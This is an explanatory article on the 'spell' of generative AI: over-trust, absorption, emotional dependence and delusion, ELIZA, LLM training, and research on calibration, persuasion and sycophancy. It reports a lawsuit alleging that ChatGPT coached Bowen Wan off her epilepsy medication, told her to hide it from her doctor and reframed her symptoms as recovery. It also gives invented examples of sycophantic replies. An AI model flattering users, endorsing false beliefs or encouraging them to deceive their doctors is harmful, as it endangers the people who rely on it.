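# The "Spell" of Generative AI: How Chatbot Conversations Draw People into Fruitless or Harmful Pursuits

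## What is the "spell" of generative AI?

The "spell" of generative AI is an informal name, not a diagnosis, for becoming so absorbed in conversation with a chatbot that one's judgement of what is true or worth doing weakens. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound. A chatbot is a program that holds a written or spoken conversation, and the best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. People use "spell" for anything from a few wasted weekends to severe mental illness, and some cases have ended in suicide or violence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) reports that in December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", where "sycophantic" means flattering.

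### Four conditions under one name

Accounts of the spell often conflate over-trust, absorption in a fruitless project, emotional dependence and delusion, but a person can experience any one of these without the others.

Over-trust means relying on a chatbot's answers more than their accuracy warrants. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa and gets a confident "no". She doesn't check the consulate's website, and the airline won't let her board. She has no feelings about the chatbot, and she drops the mistaken belief as soon as the check-in clerk shows her the rule.

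People can lose their sense of whether a project is worth doing without believing anything false. For example, a man with an idea for a gardening app might have a chatbot draft another piece of the plan each evening. After two months, he has a logo, a five-year budget and three hundred pages of text, but he has not asked a single gardener whether the app would be useful. This kind of absorption is hard to spot from outside because many worthwhile projects look much the same in their second month.

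A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort or company so much that they become distressed without it or neglect other people. One example is a student who talks every night to a companion chatbot (one that its maker designs or markets as a friend, partner or character). She has stopped answering her friends' messages and panics when the service goes down, even though she knows she is talking to a program.

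A delusion is a false belief that a person holds onto despite clear evidence against it. For example, a man might become certain that a chatbot is conscious and has chosen him to carry a message to the world. When his sister gets the same chatbot to produce the same words for her, he concludes that she has joined the people he thinks are trying to silence him.

One condition can lead into another. If the man with the gardening app asks fifty gardeners, is refused by all of them and decides that none of them can understand the idea, he has moved some way towards delusion. Researchers still count the conditions separately. Moore and colleagues cite a taxonomy of 21 psychological harms from chatbots that lists over-reliance, emotional attachment and social withdrawal as separate entries, and they limit their own study to delusional thinking. Evidence about one condition also may not apply to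 another. An experiment in which volunteers accept wrong answers to quiz questions is evidence about over-trust, but it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can make anyone delusional.

### Delusion and psychosis

The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, the DSM-5, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The word "fixed" is important because everyone holds some false beliefs, but most people give them up, perhaps reluctantly, when the evidence against them is plain. Common types of delusion include persecutory (others are plotting against me), grandiose (I have a unique power, mission or discovery) and erotomanic (a particular person is secretly in love with me). Delusions vary considerably in how firmly the person holds them, how much they affect the person's actions, and how much distress they cause.

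Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality. It may include delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) and thought or speech too disorganised for others to follow. It often makes ordinary life difficult. Someone can have a delusion without the other symptoms. Newspapers and some researchers use "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use, but the label is disputed and is not a recognised diagnosis. Moore and colleagues write "AI delusions" instead, because the term describes a symptom without assuming a diagnosis.

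People had delusions about machines long before chatbots existed. A 1919 work described the "influencing machine", an apparatus that patients with schizophrenia believed was acting on them, with parts such as invisible wires running to the bed. Unlike that imaginary machine, a chatbot is real and replies to its users.

### ELIZA

People were confiding in a computer program sixty years ago. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s so that people could converse with a computer in ordinary English. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed a reply.

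Weizenbaum set out this simple procedure in *ELIZA* (1966). The program scanned a sentence from left to right for keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. It then tried that keyword's templates until one fitted the sentence, and rearranged the pieces according to a rule. For example, one template for the keyword "you" matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule discards the first part and puts the third into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other word in the third position the same way, because the procedure does not depend on what "hate" means. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed an empty remark or brought back something it had built from an earlier sentence.

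Weizenbaum called each set of keywords and rules a script. The script that made ELIZA famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who lets the patient lead and mostly turns the patient's own words back as questions. Weizenbaum picked this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without appearing stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so they supplied the understanding that the program lacked. (In 1984 Weizenbaum said that with ten more minutes' thought he might have come up with a bartender, a remark that appears in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.)

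Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued this point further using a dialogue he had already published, in which a young woman tells DOCTOR about her boyfriend and her father. Every reply except the last responded only to the sentence immediately before it, so although the dialogue reads like one connected conversation, the reader supplies any connection they notice up to that point. When the woman typed only "Bullies", the program responded with a question about whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there, which she had mentioned near the start.

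In the best-known story about ELIZA, Weizenbaum's secretary asked to try the program, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. She had watched him work on it for a long time and knew that it was a machine. In 1967 Weizenbaum told this story as evidence of how well the program kept up its illusion. His tone had changed by 1976, when he wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that he had been startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. He had not realised that very short exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

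The secretary's story is thin evidence, because it is an anecdote from the program's author about a woman nobody has identified. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), by David M. Berry of the Eliza Archaeology project, reports that later writers have often confused her with the young woman in the printed dialogue, and that drafts in the MIT archive suggest someone tidied that dialogue before publication. The secretary was also not deluded in the clinical sense, since she wanted privacy with the machine but held no false belief about it. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. That is closer to what he later called delusional thinking, but being wrong about an unfamiliar device is still far from holding a fixed belief that survives all evidence. The secretary's story more securely shows that people can treat a program as company even when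 they know it is a program.

Writers later named this the ELIZA effect. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it as a readiness to see far more understanding in a computer's words than is warranted. It is a form of anthropomorphism, which here means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to a machine.

Weizenbaum also thought the illusion had limits. He told new users to imagine a problem and play the patient throughout, and the replies deteriorated quickly if they stepped out of the role. He expected people to excuse one odd reply and then another, until the excuses grew too large or contradicted one another and people stopped believing that the program understood them.

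### How a present-day chatbot differs

Present-day chatbots put their users under that strain far less often. They can stay on a subject for hours, whether a marriage or a theory of gravity, and their replies make sense without the pretence of a therapy session. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, treats ELIZA as the precursor of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022. Both converse in typed text, but they work very differently.

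Behind ChatGPT and its competitors is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to predict what comes next. During training the model receives a passage with the continuation hidden, for example "The doctor told me to rest and drink plenty of", and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The training procedure compares this prediction with the word that the human author in fact wrote, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there are billions, so that the right word would have scored higher. It does this an enormous number of times, over a large share of the text on the internet. In symbols, the model learns to estimate P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), the probability of the nth word given all the words before it. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which may be whole words or fragments.)

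A chatbot writes a reply by predicting a likely next word, adding it to the text, and repeating the process until the reply is complete. Predicting words well requires a great deal of information about grammar, facts and style, which is why the replies can be so useful. But the basic procedure has no separate step that checks whether a sentence is true, so a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one. Many products now include a web search or a calculator, and the results are added to the text from which the model predicts the next word.

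A model trained only in this way is bad at conversation. It may follow a question with five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model that estimates how highly people would rate a reply, and then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Much of a chatbot's courtesy and patience comes from this kind of training, as does some of its flattery, because people tend to rate agreement highly.

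The conversation so far also shapes each reply, whereas ELIZA's replies depended almost entirely on the last sentence. Each time the user sends a message, the software feeds the LLM the whole transcript again, usually with the company's own instructions at the top, and the model predicts a continuation of all of it. In ordinary use, the model does not learn during the chat. When the transcript exceeds a limit called the context window, the software must drop or condense the oldest part. Within that limit, if a user announces in his fifth message that he has found an error in Einstein's work, and the reply praises him for it, both the announcement and the praise are still part of the input when he sends his two-hundredth message. A continuation that fits such a transcript is likely to treat the discovery as real.

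Many chatbots now carry material from one session to the next. The software saves short notes about the user, such as a job, a child's name or a current project, or searches old conversations for relevant passages, and adds these to the input of the new chat. This spares people from repeating themselves, but a new chat may not give the fresh opinion they expect, because the added material can carry over enthusiasm from earlier conversations.

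Chatbots are also always available. ELIZA's users needed a terminal on a university computer, whereas a chatbot can be reached by phone at any hour and will stay on a subject for as long as the user wants. Alex Russell, Jon-Patrick Allem and colleagues surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 for a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026. Respondents who had turned to chatbots for help with their mental health most often gave constant availability as the reason, followed by feeling less judged than when talking to people, according to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026). Until recently, chatbots waited for the user to start a conversation. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026, are always on and act without a prompt, for instance by flagging a change in the user's email or calendar, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100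 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

### How many people use chatbots

By December 2026, ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, Mediasat reported. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so every day, including 4% who used them almost constantly. The most common uses were searching for information and doing tasks at work. One adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

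Russell, Allem and colleagues found higher use in their younger group. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once, and 27% within the past month. The two surveys differ in ages, dates and wording, so the gap between them does not necessarily mean that use rose. Neither percentage measures emotional dependence, since the 34% would include someone who once asked a chatbot how to calm down before an exam. Daily use for mental health support was much rarer, at 3.6%. People who had sought such support in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression, which could be because chatbots made people worse or because unhappy people were more likely to seek help from them.

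## Why do people trust fluent answers too much?

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't check the reply against their own knowledge. They rely instead on indirect signs, such as how clear and confident the reply is and whether the same source has been right before. These signs are useful when a person is answering, since hardly anyone could talk smoothly about kidney disease for ten minutes without having studied it. But an LLM can write smoothly about almost anything, and its wrong answers often look just like its right ones.

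### From easy reading to not checking

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. A statement that is easy to read feels truer, even when the ease has nothing to do with its content. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested this in 1999 by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the harder ones. The experiment varied the colour of the print, not the quality of the prose, so it supports the general idea but doesn't measure how much a chatbot's fluent writing increases people's trust in it.

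Confident wording also makes people more likely to trust an answer. A colleague who says "I'm certain" will be embarrassed if she is wrong, so it is reasonable to trust her more than someone who says "I think so". An LLM risks nothing by sounding certain, and it can state a made-up date as confidently as a correct one.

Conversation makes a chatbot seem more knowledgeable. People conclude that a listener has understood them when the listener answers their exact point and remembers what they said earlier. ELIZA's users drew this conclusion from much weaker evidence. A user who believes a chatbot understands may then assume it has other qualities that accompany understanding in people, such as expertise and a willingness to speak up when a plan is dangerous. This step is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is anecdotal, like the story about Weizenbaum's secretary.

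People also check a tool less when it is usually right. Researchers call the resulting errors automation bias, which they studied in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These volunteers missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were fully reliable, contradicted it.

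A more accurate tool may therefore leave its user with just as many mistakes. Suppose an accountant receives 1,000 figures from a program that gets one in ten wrong. She checks them carefully and catches 80 of the 100 errors, so 20 get through. After an upgrade, the program gets only one in fifty wrong. She stops checking, so all 20 errors get through. She saves a lot of time, which may well be worth it, but she would now miss an error large enough to ruin her client.

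Chatbots encourage this habit because they answer so many small questions well. Sam Nelson was a 19-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. According to their complaint, reported in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), he once told his mother that ChatGPT had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right".

### What models know and what users think they know

An LLM's internal numbers contain some information about whether its answer is likely to be correct, but little of that information reaches the user. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this loss in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice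 questions on academic and professional subjects, and others saw short trivia questions.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which the participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true".

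One comparison concerned calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. If someone gives each of ten answers a 90% chance of being right and only six are right, the error is 30 percentage points. To calculate an overall figure, the researchers sorted the ratings into groups with similar confidence and averaged the errors, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

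Here ECE is the expected calibration error, N is the total number of ratings, |Bₘ| is the number in group m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence, and acc(Bₘ) is the share of those answers that were correct. The error was much larger for the participants than for the models, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy.

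They also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect judgement 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored about 0.6.

Participants' low score for telling good answers from bad ones matters more than their overconfidence. The researchers had picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who had seen chatbots do better in daily life would naturally have guessed too high. But the mix of easy and hard questions does not explain their low score.

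In a further experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure", so they do respond when a chatbot expresses doubt. They were also more confident when the explanation was long than when it was short, and least confident when there was none. For one model, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (a score of 0.54) than with none (0.57).

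Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if an explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, using only the cases in their existing data where the two already agreed. Both the calibration gap and the gap in telling right from wrong answers narrowed. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which newer systems have since overtaken, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots.

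### How quantity persuades

The amount of text also matters when a chatbot has instructions to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

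The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversations did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not close the gap. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

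The AI's advantage over the coached debaters probably came from the length or speed of its replies. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared. The restriction changed both at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

A policy question has no agreed correct answer, and someone who hears several relevant facts for the first time may be right to change their mind. But a person in a fourteen-minute chat can't check everything in six replies of nearly 300 words each, so they have to take much of it on trust.

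### Taking on a wrong answer

Following a chatbot's advice is often sensible, which makes over-trust hard to study. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this problem by choosing questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because people seldom write about these online. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions each and could always reply that they did not know.

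In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask for AI advice. It made little difference whether people requested the advice or saw it automatically, as with an AI summary above search results. In the experiment that also measured confidence, AI advice reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

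Wrong answers carried no penalty in those conditions, so participants may have seen no reason to say "I don't know". The researchers therefore also paid some people 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no change for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI still declined only 2% of the time and were right 17% of the time. People without AI also answered too often, but they declined 21% of the time and were right 33% of the time.

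The money led people to ask for advice slightly less often and give more correct answers. In a later experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, they declined somewhat more often. But even then, people with AI declined far less often than people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues relate their results to "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, which secretly varied the AI's accuracy, people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, contrasts surrender with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over one narrow task and keeps control of the reasoning. A student is offloading if she works out how to solve a problem and uses a calculator for the long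 division, but surrendering if she pastes the whole problem into a chatbot and copies the solution.

The experiments show that people can stop noticing the limits of their own knowledge as soon as an answer is available, which leaves them no reason to look further. The film questions don't show how often this does harm. The participants had no personal stake in the colour of a football shirt, and when the researchers tried newer models, these often answered correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest question.

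### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge how much a chatbot helps them, even in work they know well. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has been studying this among programmers (METR, 2026). Its original trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

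The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the result concerns the tools of early 2025. The developers were experts judging their own work, and nobody was flattering them, yet they thought the tools had sped them up. A plausible explanation is that reading and correcting a draft feels easier than writing one, even when it takes longer.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, and this time developers appeared to work faster with AI. Ten developers from the original trial finished tasks 18% faster with it, and 47 new recruits finished them 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include no change. METR suspects that the true gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back certain tasks in case they had to do them by hand. METR's *February 2026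 progress report* (2026) concludes that more recent models seem to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the gain reliably. The slowdown from early 2025 is therefore not evidence that AI slows programmers down today. However, METR still warns that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable.

### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking the medicine that controlled her epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal, and in October they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and the chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), so the record is unusually full. (The newspaper is itself suing OpenAI over copyright,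 and OpenAI denies those claims.)

According to the Times's reconstruction, published in The Indian Express as *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy*, Wan had been on disability leave from Amazon since 2021 and rarely went out because she feared having a seizure in public. She began using ChatGPT in 2023 for relationship advice and help with insurance and benefits. By 2025 she was sending more than 1,500 messages a week, and she told the chatbot she had started to see it as a friend.

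That year she asked ChatGPT about a new antidepressant. It helped her write to her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, to request a different drug at a low dose. When he replied that such a low dose was unlikely to help, ChatGPT suggested that she accept his prescription and take less. She asked whether she could cut the pills without telling him, and it replied, "Yes, you can absolutely do that".

In November 2025, Wan learned that Amazon would lay her off. She needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States, and she worried that her epilepsy medicine, lamotrigine, was slowing her speech. In January she asked ChatGPT about cutting her daily dose from 400 milligrams to 300. The chatbot called this reasonable, and as she asked about lower doses, it drew up new schedules. At first it suggested that she consult a doctor, but within hours it praised her for not relying on a doctor's prescription.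 Doctors normally spread such a reduction over months, and Poolos told the Times that he would not have considered it for her.

As the dose fell, Wan reported confusion and lost time. ChatGPT described these as signs of recovery, calling one lapse in consciousness her brain's "low-power mode". The Times counted at least 158 occasions when she expressed concern about the withdrawal. Știrile ProTV's *O tânără din SUA a fost găsită moartă*, a Romanian report based on earlier coverage, says that she asked a few days before her death whether she should restart the drug, and that the chatbot told her to stay at zero the next day.

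Wan took her last dose around 10 February and died on or about 12 February. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, the level of lamotrigine in her blood was about one-fifth of the usual minimum for treatment. OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said that she had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that newer models better recognise when someone may need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. The company had not yet answered the complaint in court when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* appeared, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

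Much of this account resembles the experiments. The chatbot had been useful for years on smaller matters, and it supplied a fluent explanation for each alarming symptom. Benjamin Schenck, a lawyer for the family, said ChatGPT used what Wan told it to present itself as a "comforting and knowledgeable and warm guide", according to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*. Wan also had her own reasons. She disliked the drug's side effects, had adjusted her medication before, and proposed the lower doses herself. The model she used, GPT-4o, had a reputation for agreeing too readily with its users, which is a problem with the chatbot as well as with the person trusting it.

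Wan did not trust the chatbot blindly. She raised concerns 158 times, but she raised them with the same chatbot that had produced the plan. Poolos did not know that she was using ChatGPT to write to him, and by her parents' account the chatbot encouraged her to hide the withdrawal from her doctors. Her father learned of the withdrawal in early February and begged her to listen to her doctors. Her mother told the Times, "It's like she was under a spell."

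### When trust is justified

People may trust chatbots because chatbots are now very good. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to an OpenAI figure reported by IBTimes UK, and one death is not enough to tell how often the answers are dangerous. People can also trust a chatbot too little. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants went along with the model on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

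The objection has merit, which is the reason to aim for calibrated trust rather than general suspicion. Trust is calibrated when a person's confidence in a chatbot's answers matches how often those answers are right. Someone who is 95% sure of answers that are right 95% of the time is well calibrated, but she may still have no idea which 5% are wrong, so she also needs to consider how serious an error would be.

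Checking an answer is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L > c, where p is the chance that the answer is right, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the effort of a check that would catch the error. Suppose that when the traveller asked a chatbot whether she needed a visa, such answers were right 98% of the time. If a mistake would lose her two days, or 2,880 minutes, the expected loss is 0.02 × 2,880, or about 58 minutes, so spending five minutes on the consulate's website is worthwhile. If she had asked when a café opens, and a mistake would delay her by half an hour, the expected loss would be 36 seconds, and she could reasonably go without checking.

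The rule is only as good as the estimate of p, and people learn to estimate p from feedback. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within minutes that something is wrong. Feedback on a business plan may take a year to arrive, and someone with a new theory of gravity may never get any unless a physicist agrees to read it. A chatbot's record on easy questions, such as recipes and train times, is a poor guide to how well it will answer harder ones. When someone asks whether their idea is brilliant or their symptom harmless, the answer depends heavily on their account, which may leave out details a doctor or a sceptical friend would have asked about.

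## Why do chatbots flatter and agree?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user whether or not this is accurate or deserved. For example, when Bowen Wan proposed ever lower doses of her epilepsy medicine, her chatbot called her plans reasonable. This tendency comes mostly from training, not from a rule telling the chatbot to flatter. What the chatbot has been told about the user can make it stronger.

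### Forms of sycophancy

A chatbot may agree with an opinion because the user has stated it. Suppose a man writes that he thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks if that's right. The chatbot says yes, though it would have said no if he had asked without giving his view.

A chatbot may also drop a correct answer when a user challenges it. A student asks how many chromosomes a human body cell normally has, and the chatbot says 46. She replies, "I don't think that's right," without giving a reason. The chatbot apologises and tells her the number is 48.

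People can easily fail to notice that a chatbot's praise is undeserved, because they usually hope to hear it. For example, a best man pastes in a twenty-minute wedding speech that is mostly about the groom's former girlfriend. The chatbot calls it heartfelt and funny and suggests a stronger last line, but doesn't mention the length or the girlfriend.

A chatbot can also validate conduct or feelings without getting any fact wrong. A mother writes that she read her daughter's diary and is furious that the girl has stopped speaking to her. The chatbot tells her that she acted out of love and has every right to be angry. Her anger may well deserve sympathy, but the reply leaves out the daughter's side.

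A chatbot is right to agree with a true statement, so researchers need to know whether agreement was warranted before they count it as a fault. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only "inappropriate agreement", where a reply endorses something that called for correction or doubt.

### Early tests

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. They asked the chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, then asked again with a sentence such as "I really like the argument" added. Comments on the same text were more favourable when the user claimed to like it and harsher when the user claimed to dislike it.

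In another test, the researchers answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Chatbots sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even when they had rated their confidence in the first answer as high. Suggesting a wrong answer with the words "but I'm really not sure" lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. The chatbots also repeated users' mistakes. When a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, a chatbot might analyse it as Plath's, even though it named Donne when asked who wrote the poem.

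A chatbot that changes its answer when challenged may be correcting a mistake rather than giving in. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that a single "flip rate" counts both. In about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven recent models, they found one model that reworked the problem and corrected itself, and another that abandoned correct answers without showing any working. The models most easily swayed by a simple challenge were generally not those most easily swayed by a user who asserted the opposite answer. A chatbot therefore has no single level of sycophancy that one test could measure.

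### How training amplifies a small preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a reward model, the second model that learns to score replies from people's choices. A common version, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores mean people would choose each reply half the time. If people choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects him 55% of the time, the agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher.

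The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores, while limiting how far it drifts from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised form of this step, in which the result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β stands for how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

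Suppose that before this step a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time and otherwise corrects it, and that every agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher than every correction. With the raters' preference fixed at 55 to 45, the model will agree 34% of the time when β is 1, 54% when β is 5, and 76% when β is 10.

The starting point also matters. If the same model had agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the strongest of these settings would raise that to about 7%, so the model would still usually reject the belief. But real replies vary in score, and under strong pressure the highest scores count most. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can make agreement more likely even when corrections score better on average. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this shifted behaviour in every setup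 they tried.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters prefer agreement, using 15,000 pairs of replies from a public set of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people had chosen. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful replies.

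The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the most persuasive false replies from thousands of attempts.

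Human judges also did worse as the misconceptions got harder. The misconceptions were attributed to other people, so the false replies did not flatter the judges. The judges had no internet access, and some probably could not tell which reply was true. A rater can therefore teach a chatbot to agree with falsehoods by trusting well-written answers too much, even if the rater has no taste for flattery.

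Human ratings don't fully explain sycophancy. Some forms of it increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the earlier stages, in which a model learns from ordinary text and example replies, probably contribute too. When they instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, two forms of sycophancy declined.

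Bhattacharjee and colleagues cast further doubt on the idea that people simply reward flattery. They examined three sets of human comparisons between replies. In the set that Sharma and colleagues had also used, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in the second set and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right.

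When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, however, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Annotators in the third set, which researchers had designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A small average preference also fits the account by Shapira and colleagues, in which a slight tilt is enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model may learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where agreement was correct, but they did not test this by training models on the comparisons.

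Developers now also use LLMs as raters, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an LLM to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, and on criteria for the opposite of each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training on the values and 36.9% after training on their opposites. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected an effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

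### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this going wrong in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and explained what had happened in two public accounts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the longer one.

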